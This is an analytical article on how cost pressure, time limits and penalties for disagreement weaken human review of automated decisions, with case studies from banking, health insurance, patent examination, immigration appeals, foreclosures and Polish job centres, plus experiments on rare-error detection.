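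Under its "flat cost paradigm", TD expected each department's budget to stay the same from year to year. It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Between 2014 and 2022 it added no monitoring rules and removed at least nine. Almost all of the few changes it made reduced the number of alerts, as the bank intended.

The biggest gap came from transactions that were never checked against a threshold. TD's monitoring software did not receive domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques or several other kinds of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, this left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or $18.3 trillion. U.S. Bank could sample the alerts just below its limits, but TD could not do the same with its excluded transactions because they had no scores.

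Even a transaction that reached the software might have no chance of raising an alert. In 2020 TD added Zelle, a phone payment service, to two existing rules for wire transfers, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 over 30 days, so it could hardly ever trigger the rules. In 2021 TD told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle.

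Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD, and the bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Many of the transactions in the 92% that TD excluded from monitoring were low-risk, so that figure doesn't measure how much crime the bank missed. The link between the software settings and missed crime is clearer for cash. Around 2011, TD switched off several rules for large cash activity by businesses, intending to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022. Two of the networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars while the rules were off.

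Cost pressure was one of several causes. TD blamed its old technology for some of the delays, and criminals bribed branch staff. Some employees also noticed the laundering without any alert, including a store manager who wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

### EviCore's adjustable threshold

When a bank doesn't review a transaction, it saves an investigator's time and usually loses nothing until a regulator notices. But an insurer generally has to approve a treatment request it doesn't review and pay for the treatment, so pressure to cut costs can lead it to send more cases to human reviewers.

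In a 2024 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica described how this works at EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. EviCore's algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval. It can approve requests but not deny them. The rest go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a denial. Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review, a setting some insiders called "the dial". For example, the company could get more denials by reviewing every request with an estimated chance of approval below 95%, rather than only those below 75%.

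Suppose that moving the dial from 75% to 95% sends 250 more requests to doctors for review, and that they deny 10% of them. At $50 each, the extra reviews cost $12,500. If each denied procedure would have cost $3,500, roughly the price of a heart catheterisation, the 25 denials avoid $87,500 in payments. The extra human review therefore saves $75,000, whether or not the denials were correct.

EviCore's contracts can strengthen this incentive. Some pay a flat rate, but under others EviCore takes on the cost of claims and, if that cost falls below a target, keeps all or part of the difference. EviCore told insurers to expect to save $3 for every $1 they spent on its services. Former employees said it sometimes raised the threshold without clients' knowledge when savings looked too small to justify a contract. It also lowered the threshold when doctors or employers complained about denials.

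Nearly all of the former employees spoke anonymously. Cigna said EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care", and that its reviews protected patients from unnecessary treatment. Cigna's statement can be true even if the dial works as the employees described, because a reviewer may find a good reason to refuse a doubtful request. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward lower spending.

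### Why CVS kept its authorizations

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report on Medicare Advantage insurers by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites internal documents from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per approval. Denying 225,000 requests for such admissions had saved it $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 per denial.

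CVS had tested a model for automatic approvals in 2019, on nearly half a million past requests from Medicare Advantage members. It compared two settings:

| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise savings | 1.5% | gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximise automatic approvals | 2.1% | loss of more than $400,000 |

A "mistake" was an automatic approval that CVS staff thought should have been a denial. A difference of 0.6 percentage points added more than $8 million in medical costs, which wiped out the extra savings on reviewers' time. Because the test treated the staff's judgement as correct, it could not reveal requests they had wrongly refused.

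The mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute care (care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay) and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. CVS therefore considered automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests. It began using the model in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities.

A March 2022 meeting agenda recorded that CVS had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests that needed authorization rose by 57.5%, while membership grew by about 40%.

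For 2019, CVS projected that the division handling Medicare Advantage would receive 16% more requests for procedures and that the clinical team would shrink from 242 people to 220. Without software to handle some of the requests, each reviewer would have had about 28% more. CVS was developing automatic approvals that would let staff concentrate on procedures with a "significant" chance of denial. It told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to approve more requests automatically, and that its software could not issue final denials.

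### UnitedHealthcare's models and its rising denials

In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases that it "force pended", or held for the review team. To decide which cases to hold, the model weighed the requested service's existing denial rate, its potential for fraud and waste, and how much the company would save on reviewers' labour by approving automatically.

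The committee heard in April that early tests had sped up handling and increased denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. In May members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates", but they tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether some automatic decisions should go to people instead.

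The committee also approved a separate tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points clinicians to relevant evidence in a patient's file. In tests it cut review time by six to ten minutes a case. Clinicians still had to check the evidence, and the company said the tool alone was never a valid basis for a decision.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with these projects, but the Senate documents do not prove that automation caused it. Clinicians still issued the denials. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the minutes show only that clinicians who used the model denied requests more often. If the model helped them find evidence they would have missed, some of the extra denials may have been correct.

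Other things changed in the same period. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare began moving the management of post-acute care to its sister company naviHealth, which had its own algorithm and, according to press reports, strict targets for staff. Denials can also rise without new software. At Humana, another large insurer, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the hospitals' high cost. The subcommittee found no evidence that predictive software was responsible. The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. Humana had relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic, and its 2022 rate was only 7% above its 2019 rate. To isolate the effect of UnitedHealthcare's model, an investigator would need to know which requests the model sent to reviewers and how clinicians decided similar requests without it.

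## How little time per case turns review into a signature

A threshold or an alert cap determines how many cases reach people. The average time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by that number. Ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day can spend 126 seconds on each case if they get 2,000 a day, but less than 13 seconds if they get 20,000. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about a page in 126 seconds and two or three sentences in 13. The organisation would need 100 reviewers to give all 20,000 cases 126 seconds each.

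### What a reviewer drops first

Suppose the steps of a review take these times, which are invented:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the recommendation and the summary | 10 seconds |
| Open the file and check the main facts | 60 seconds |
| Find a missing fact, for example by phone | 5 minutes |
| Write reasons for disagreeing | 10 minutes |

At 2,000 cases a day, each reviewer receives 200. Reading every summary and opening every file takes 14,000 of the reviewer's 25,200 seconds. The remaining time is enough to write reasons for 18 disagreements, or 12 if each also requires a phone call.

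At 20,000 cases a day, each reviewer receives 2,000, and reading the summaries alone takes 20,000 seconds. The reviewer could open 86 files in the time left, but would then have no time to act on them. Opening a file and writing up a disagreement takes 11 minutes, so the reviewer can override at most seven decisions a day, or 0.35% of the queue, however bad the software is. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, at least 93 of the 100 errors in that queue will get through.

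Reviewers who are short of time first stop making phone calls, then stop reading the files. They also stop writing reasons, which they owe only when they disagree with the software. Besides adding random mistakes, a shortage of time pushes decisions towards whichever outcome takes the least work, which for someone checking software is usually the recommendation on the screen.

### Patent examiners with half the time

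The best causal evidence on time pressure comes from people who decided cases without a software recommendation, so it does not measure how much automation bias would add to the effect.

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Granting therefore takes the least work. Each promotion to a higher pay grade also cuts the examiner's allotted time per application by about 10% to 15%. For an application on artificial intelligence, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade (GS-7) to 23.4 hours at a senior one (GS-14).

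In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure the effect of review time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so examiners should not have received better inventions after promotion.

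| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | up 10 to 19 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | down 5 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 55% | down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | down 7 points |

The second and third rows suggest how the extra grants came about. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Rejections of this kind take the most time, and they declined the most.

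The last row tests whether the extra patents deserved to be granted. It covers inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. The average quality of US patents fell as examiners granted more of them, so the additional ones must have been worse than average.

Promotion raises examiners' pay as well as changing their time per case. But examiners also get pay rises within a grade, and their grant rates don't keep climbing when they do. The last two promotions bring less supervision, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may relax informally, but reply that an examiner who was merely slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections.

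The study assumes that examiners with enough time decide correctly, and foreign decisions are only a rough check on that. Its examiners also had tens of hours per case, not seconds. The effect probably runs in the same direction for people who review automated decisions, but its size may differ.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would mean roughly 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. It would also increase salary costs or lengthen the queue, and delay harms inventors with good applications. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that more examination time might not be worth the money, since few patents reach court. But by Frakes and Wasserman's rough calculation, the savings on litigation would exceed the extra salaries. The USPTO would pay those salaries, while most of the savings would go to companies that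 would otherwise have sued each other.

Patent examiners still have little time for each application, an average of 20 hours according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In most of GAO's six focus groups, examiners said they often don't finish searching for earlier inventions. Some also said that applicants exploit the time limits by rewriting their claims after the first rejection, when the examiner has much less time left. One said the allowance for a final rejection was four hours. USPTO officials told GAO that extra time brings diminishing returns.

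In October 2025 the USPTO raised the minimum output for a satisfactory rating from 95% to 100% of an examiner's target, according to its *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). An examiner who only just meets the standard now has about 5% less time per application. If Frakes and Wasserman's results scale down proportionally, that would raise the examiner's grant rate by about one percentage point.

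The office also doubled the minimum number of in-depth quality reviews to four per examiner each quarter, and supervisors now briefly check every first decision by senior examiners. These checks could offset the loss of time, but GAO had found that supervisors didn't have to choose work at random and that examiners could pass even if all their reviewed work contained errors. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip.

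### One member instead of three

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, hears appeals against immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders. In early 2002 it had a backlog of about 56,000 cases. Three-member panels had normally decided appeals, but in March the Board extended a faster procedure to most of its cases. Under this procedure, a single member could decide an appeal and uphold the judge's decision without writing an opinion. That August the Department of Justice (2002) issued a rule that made single-member review the "dominant method" and provided for a smaller Board of 11 members.

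When the Board of Immigration Appeals affirms a decision without opinion, its members save the time it takes to write reasons. A regulation fixes the order's wording, so the person facing deportation can't tell from the order whether anyone read the file.

The law firm Dorsey & Whitney studied the changes for the American Bar Association. According to a summary on the American Immigration Lawyers Association's website, these affirmances rose from 10% of the Board's decisions to more than 50%. The share of decisions that favoured the immigrant fell from one in four to one in ten. According to the summary, single-member review creates an incentive, "whether conscious or unconscious", to rubber-stamp.

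This is weaker evidence than the patent study because several things changed at once. The Board was clearing a backlog and may have started with the weakest appeals. The August rule also limited how far members could re-examine the facts, but it applied only to later appeals, so it can't explain the start of the decline. In 2006 the Department of Justice defended the system, saying that every appeal received the necessary time and that single members sometimes wrote detailed decisions. A federal appeals court had already held in *Denko v. INS* that affirmance without opinion was constitutional, but a lawful procedure can still produce more errors. To count those errors, someone would have to give three-member panels a random sample of the same appeals.

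### Appeals courts flooded with someone else's cases

Many people who lost at the Board turned to the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of them had started their cases in areas covered by the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which covers the western states. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%. Congress had created no new appellate judgeships since 1990.

Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used the surge to test whether busy judges examine cases less closely. He excluded the immigration cases because their quality had obviously changed, and looked at civil appeals in areas such as contracts, employment and copyright. These reached the courts separately, so the surge could affect them only by taking up the courts' time.

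Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of the civil decisions it reviewed and the Ninth about 13%. Three years in, both rates had fallen by roughly four percentage points, a drop of around a third. Rates in the other regional courts changed little. The fall remained when Huang excluded cases involving people without lawyers, and when he also excluded cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with immigration work.

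An earlier shortage of judges in the Second Circuit provides a second test. By spring 1998, five of the court's thirteen seats were vacant. Reversals fell as vacancies increased and recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, while reversals first fell and then rose.

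Huang's data don't identify individual judges or show what they stopped doing. The appeals judge Ruggero Aldisert had warned that busy courts might uphold decisions because a reversal requires a "time-consuming, researched opinion". A more respectable explanation is that a judge with little time to study a case has less reason to prefer their own view to the trial judge's, so deferring may be the best way to avoid mistakes.

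That argument applies to software too. A reviewer with 13 seconds and a fairly accurate recommendation may well make fewer errors by accepting it than by guessing. But a review that simply accepts the recommendation adds nothing to the software's accuracy, so the organisation can't count it as a safeguard.

The Board's faster procedure also moved some of the work to the courts, where people appealing over a contract or a copyright became less likely to win.

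### Signing foreclosure affidavits by the thousand

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a homeowner who has stopped paying the mortgage. The lender usually supports its claim with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the records and states how much the borrower owes. The court may then rule without a trial, so it relies on the employee to have checked the records.

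After the housing crash, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, had to produce far more foreclosure documents. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in depositions that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That allows about 53 seconds for each, assuming 21 working days of seven hours. More damagingly, he said that he didn't check that the supporting documents were attached and that no notary watched him sign, although the affidavits stated that one had.

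The practice became known as robo-signing. In October 2010 the HUD Office of Inspector General, the US housing department's watchdog, began reviewing the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. Swanson's *OIG Audit* reports that one Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years, which would allow about three minutes for each if the manager did nothing else. Three minutes might be enough to compare one figure with a computer record, so the total alone doesn't prove that nobody checked.

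According to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*, managers at Bank of America and Wells Fargo were swamped with delinquent loans and pressed staff to process documents faster without proper review. Credit Slips' *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012) adds that superiors directed many of the abuses and judged employees on volume without regard for accuracy.

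In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement also covered other mistreatment of borrowers. Bank of America told HuffPost that the problems were more than a year old and that it had dealt with them. Citigroup said it had new procedures to stop foreclosures based on defective affidavits, and Ally, GMAC's parent company, said it regretted "possible procedural deficiencies".

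An affidavit could be false even when the borrower had fallen behind on payments, because the employee had sworn to checking the records without having done so. If the servicers' records were usually right, checking each one would have prevented few wrongful foreclosures, so skipping the check would have seemed to do little harm.

### Fast because skilled, or fast because careless

Experienced reviewers often need less time. A physician who has read thousands of scans may notice in seconds what a trainee would take minutes to find, so requiring both to spend ten minutes would waste the physician's time. The speed of content moderators who work to quotas, or of lawyers who sign debt suits in bulk, could likewise reflect either skill or neglect.

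The patent data support part of this objection. Examiners who stayed at the same grade, with the same time allowance, eventually granted fewer patents as they gained experience. After about nine years at GS-14, their grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than just after promotion. They also made more obviousness rejections, which suggests that they were getting better at the hardest part of the job. But grant rates jumped when promotions cut examiners' hours, so the office was taking away more time than they had gained by becoming faster.

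Average handle time can't distinguish skilled review from neglect. Suppose two reviewers both average 60 seconds over 100 cases. One spends 20 seconds on each of 90 easy cases and seven minutes on each of the other ten, while the other spends 60 seconds on every case. The first looks like an expert who recognises the difficult cases, and the second may be working to a time limit. An organisation can see this difference in its logs if it has an independent measure of difficulty, such as the number of conflicting records in a file.

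The pattern still doesn't prove that the quick decisions were right, but an independent second review of a random sample can test that. If the fast reviewer's error rate is as low as that of slower colleagues with similar cases, the speed probably comes from skill. The cases must be similar because a supervisor may send the easy ones to the fastest reviewer.

An organisation could measure the effect of time directly in a trial by randomly giving the same reviewers two minutes for some cases and six for others, and including some recommendations it knew to be wrong. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors at either speed, they would not need the extra four minutes. If they caught 40% in two minutes and 80% in six, the shorter limit would be causing them to miss errors, and the organisation could calculate the salary cost of each additional error caught.

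## How targets and paperwork discourage disagreement

A reviewer who has time to read the whole file may still sign a recommendation they think is wrong. Agreeing usually takes one click, whereas disagreeing takes longer and may hurt the reviewer's standing, and the benefit of a corrected decision goes mostly to somebody else. This differs from automation bias because a reviewer who faces a penalty for disagreeing can recognize the error and still approve the recommendation.

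### The price of departing from a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this situation mathematically. Software recommends one of two actions, and a reviewer who knows some things the software doesn't makes the choice. The reviewer wants the right outcome as much as the organisation does, but faces an extra personal penalty for rejecting the recommendation and being wrong. The penalty might be an audit, a reprimand or just the discomfort of having wrongly gone against advice.

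Suppose the software recommends sending a patient home from a nursing home, and the reviewer thinks there is a chance q that the patient isn't ready. Let w be the cost of a wasted week of care, h the harm of sending someone home too soon, and x the reviewer's extra cost for wrongly extending a stay against the recommendation. The reviewer extends the stay when

q × h > (1 − q) × (w + x)

which is the same as q > (w + x) / (w + h + x).

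If w is 1, h is 4 and x is zero, the reviewer extends the stay whenever the chance that the patient isn't ready exceeds 20%. If x is 3, the chance has to exceed 50%. For a patient with a 40% chance of not being ready, the costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost without the penalty | Expected cost as the reviewer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the stay | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × (1 + 3) = 2.4 |
| Send the patient home | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |

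The reviewer sends the patient home, even though extending the stay is the better decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty can worsen decisions but never improve them, and that in some settings giving a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The distortion tends to be greatest in uncertain cases. A reviewer who is sure the software is wrong still overrides it, because there is no risk of being proved wrong.

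Paperwork can discourage disagreement more, because the reviewer has to do it even when the override is correct. We can account for this burden by adding a constant, k, to the right-hand side of the first formula. With no penalty for mistakes and a k of 1, the reviewer needs to be more than 40% sure that the patient isn't ready. With a k of 4, the reviewer never disagrees, even when certain.

### naviHealth's 1% target

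naviHealth, UnitedHealthcare's sister company, manages post-acute care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns both companies, bought it in May 2020. Its nH Predict software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how much care the patient will need, how long they will stay in a nursing home and on what date they will leave. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe what naviHealth did with those estimates.

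A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the diagnosis and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs using a spoon or the toilet. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, the software estimated a 17-day stay. The case manager also gathers the medical records, then either asks for a longer stay or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A naviHealth physician makes the final decision.

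Several former employees found the software useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected that after the takeover its estimated date became a target they had to meet. In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted number of days. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%.

The target applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One patient could stay much longer if others left early. The 2023 total also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back into hospital, and their return could improve the case manager's figure.

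Suppose a case manager has 40 patients in a month, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The target allows fewer than seven extra days in total. LeadingAge, a group representing nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient whose stay the software predicted would last 13.2 days, but who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would need more than twice the extra days allowed for the whole month.

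Meeting such a target also depends heavily on luck. If the predictions were right on average, and patients' real needs varied around them independently with a standard deviation of eight days, a case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would still miss the target in about 45% of months.

naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it had based the target on company-wide data, where this kind of luck would mostly cancel out. It said that the target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that they didn't apply it to individual patients. But former case managers said that supervisors concentrated on it and that missing it could cost them their jobs. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed deadlines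 for paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

### Asking a physician who usually refuses

Case managers could still ask for a longer stay, but those who spoke to STAT said physicians refused most of their requests. Staff who asked repeatedly had to explain themselves, and managers questioned whether they needed retraining. Supervisors also asked case managers why so many of their patients appealed. When staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote. (naviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.)

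If physicians grant one request in five, the expected benefit of asking is a fifth of what it would be if they granted every request, while the manager's questions are just as unpleasant. Some case managers will stop asking. Their disagreement then doesn't appear in the physicians' override rate, because the physicians receive a recommendation to stop paying and approve it.

Until November 2023, naviHealth did not let case managers approve nursing-home rehabilitation for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home, or for many people with dementia or open wounds. Case managers had to send these requests to a physician. A current employee and a former one said the physicians usually refused. The company said it had sent complex cases to the people best qualified to decide them, and had later found that case managers could handle more of them. It said it did not know its denial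 rates for these cases.

In June 2024, after this rule was removed, naviHealth was still denying nursing-home residents admission to skilled nursing care more than three times as often as other Medicare Advantage members, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Nursing-home residents may need different care from other patients, so the gap does not show how many denials were wrong.

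### What the rise in denials can prove

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the insurer. By June 2024 the rate was 12.9%, according to the senators' letter.

This increase came before the 1% target, which naviHealth introduced in 2023. Both that target and the looser one before it covered how long patients stayed after admission, whereas the Senate figures count patients whom the insurer refused to admit. The increase is consistent with a company trying to reduce nursing-home care in several ways at once, but it doesn't show how much any target contributed.

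Accounts also differ on whether nH Predict influenced admissions. A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described a care coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to determine the best place for further care. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm made no decisions about admission, and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. But a current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the software to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. Both accounts could be true, since a score can influence a screening without formally deciding it.

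The company has made the same distinction about lengths of stay. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the software's predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told STAT that medical directors base denials on Medicare's coverage criteria and that naviHealth did not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. A lawsuit over the algorithm has been running since November 2023 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*).

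The company also had a legitimate reason to want shorter stays. For decades, nursing homes had kept some patients longer than necessary because they earned more that way. Many patients would also rather be at home. Lynch herself thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support a longer stay for one 78-year-old man who still couldn't climb his stairs after a knee operation. But her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom.

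### Polish job centres and the typed justification

Public agencies can discourage disagreement without any profit motive. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories. The software scored 24 items, including age, education and interview answers. It placed about a third of people in the lowest category, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they could not appeal.

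The counsellor who did the interview could change the category, but had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the category in only 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so many of them knew how.

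Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the time it took to write a justification and partly to the possibility that the ministry would check it. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. A justification that took three minutes to write would have lengthened the average case by more than half. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of paperwork from that of a heavy caseload, and the same form would have been less of a deterrent in an office with fewer cases.

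The 0.58% also leaves out less visible ways of disagreeing. Counsellors asked open questions and then chose from a list of answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor sometimes ticked "too much competition" instead. Choosing a different answer could change the score without a typed justification. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, says in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) that some clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others adjusted the category to match what the unemployed person expected. The requirement to justify changes may therefore have led some counsellors to express disagreement through the answers they chose, where the ministry couldn't see it.

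Sztandar-Sztanderska's later study of the same system, *How Context Matters* (2025), argues that research on human oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how counsellors supervise the software. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it breached data protection standards.

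### The Home Office's accept button

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement action against migrants. The department has said that a person reviews every recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. This makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it, but doesn't prove that officials accept bad ones.

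### When a cost on disagreement is useful

A serious argument for these rules is that reviewers left to themselves can be arbitrary. Before Poland introduced profiling, critics said its job centres treated similar people differently across regions and favoured those who would find work most easily. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts that the government presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. A written reason can deter a counsellor from acting on a whim or a prejudice. It also gives a supervisor something to check and shows developers where the software fails.

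Requiring explanations only from reviewers who disagree also takes much less staff time. If reviewers override 50 of 1,000 recommendations and each explanation takes ten minutes, the explanations take about eight hours, compared with about 167 hours for explaining all 1,000 decisions. An agency could adopt this requirement to save time without meaning to suppress disagreement.

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the penalty makes decisions worse, but their model assumes that reviewers interpret their information correctly. Real reviewers may be overconfident. In the nursing-home example, suppose a reviewer believes a patient has a 40% chance of not being ready, when the true chance is 10%. Sending the patient home is then the better choice, and the penalty prevents a mistake. The case for the penalty is therefore strongest where reviewers' overrides are usually wrong.

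An organisation could test whether requiring written justification for overrides mostly prevents mistaken overrides or correct ones. It could waive the requirement for a random half of its reviewers and have independent experts check the additional overrides. If most were correct, the requirement would be leading reviewers to accept bad decisions to save a few minutes of typing.

naviHealth's target is harder to defend on these grounds than a written justification, because it rewarded case managers for matching the prediction whether or not the prediction was right. Two case managers who both follow a bad estimate are perfectly consistent. The estimates also came from how long earlier patients had stayed, which depended on more than their health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or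 have poor insurance. An algorithm that learns from their stays will predict short stays for similar patients, and a target based on it will then enforce them.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two ways to reduce the distortion. If reviewers follow one recommendation too readily, the software can give it less often. It can also withhold advice when its prediction is least certain. A reviewer who gets no recommendation has nothing to depart from and can use their own knowledge freely, but loses the information in the software's prediction. Withholding advice therefore makes sense mainly in borderline cases, where that prediction is of little use.

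## What human reviewers add, according to experiments

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 60. But if the reviewer also wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 errors, and the review raises the total from 200 to 238.

Let p again be the chance that the software is wrong and d the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and let f be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only when

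p × d > (1 − p) × f

In this example, the reviewer would have to keep f below about 0.6%. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would correct 600 errors and add 80. A reviewer who helps when the software is poor can therefore do harm when it is good, even if their skill hasn't changed.

The rule weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. If the 60 corrected errors were refusals of urgent surgery and the 98 new ones were payments for unnecessary scans, the review would probably be worth having. Organisations seldom know their own d and f, but experimenters can measure both because they know the right answers or have a good estimate of them.

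### Rare errors are easy to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

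Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a radiologist may read hundreds of normal images in a row. Someone checking software with a 0.4% error rate is in a similar position, and errors become rarer as the software improves. But reading a benefits file is a different task from searching an image, so rarity may have a larger or smaller effect there.

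Inattention partly explains why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses when targets were rare to mind wandering.

The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes later experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly and had two people search together. Neither improved detection. Detection did improve when they inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and gave people feedback during them, but people also raised more false alarms, so d and f increased together. An organisation that plants errors in its queue, as the EDPS suggests for measuring reviewers, might get a similar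 benefit by telling reviewers which ones they missed, but it would also have to watch for extra wrong reversals.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

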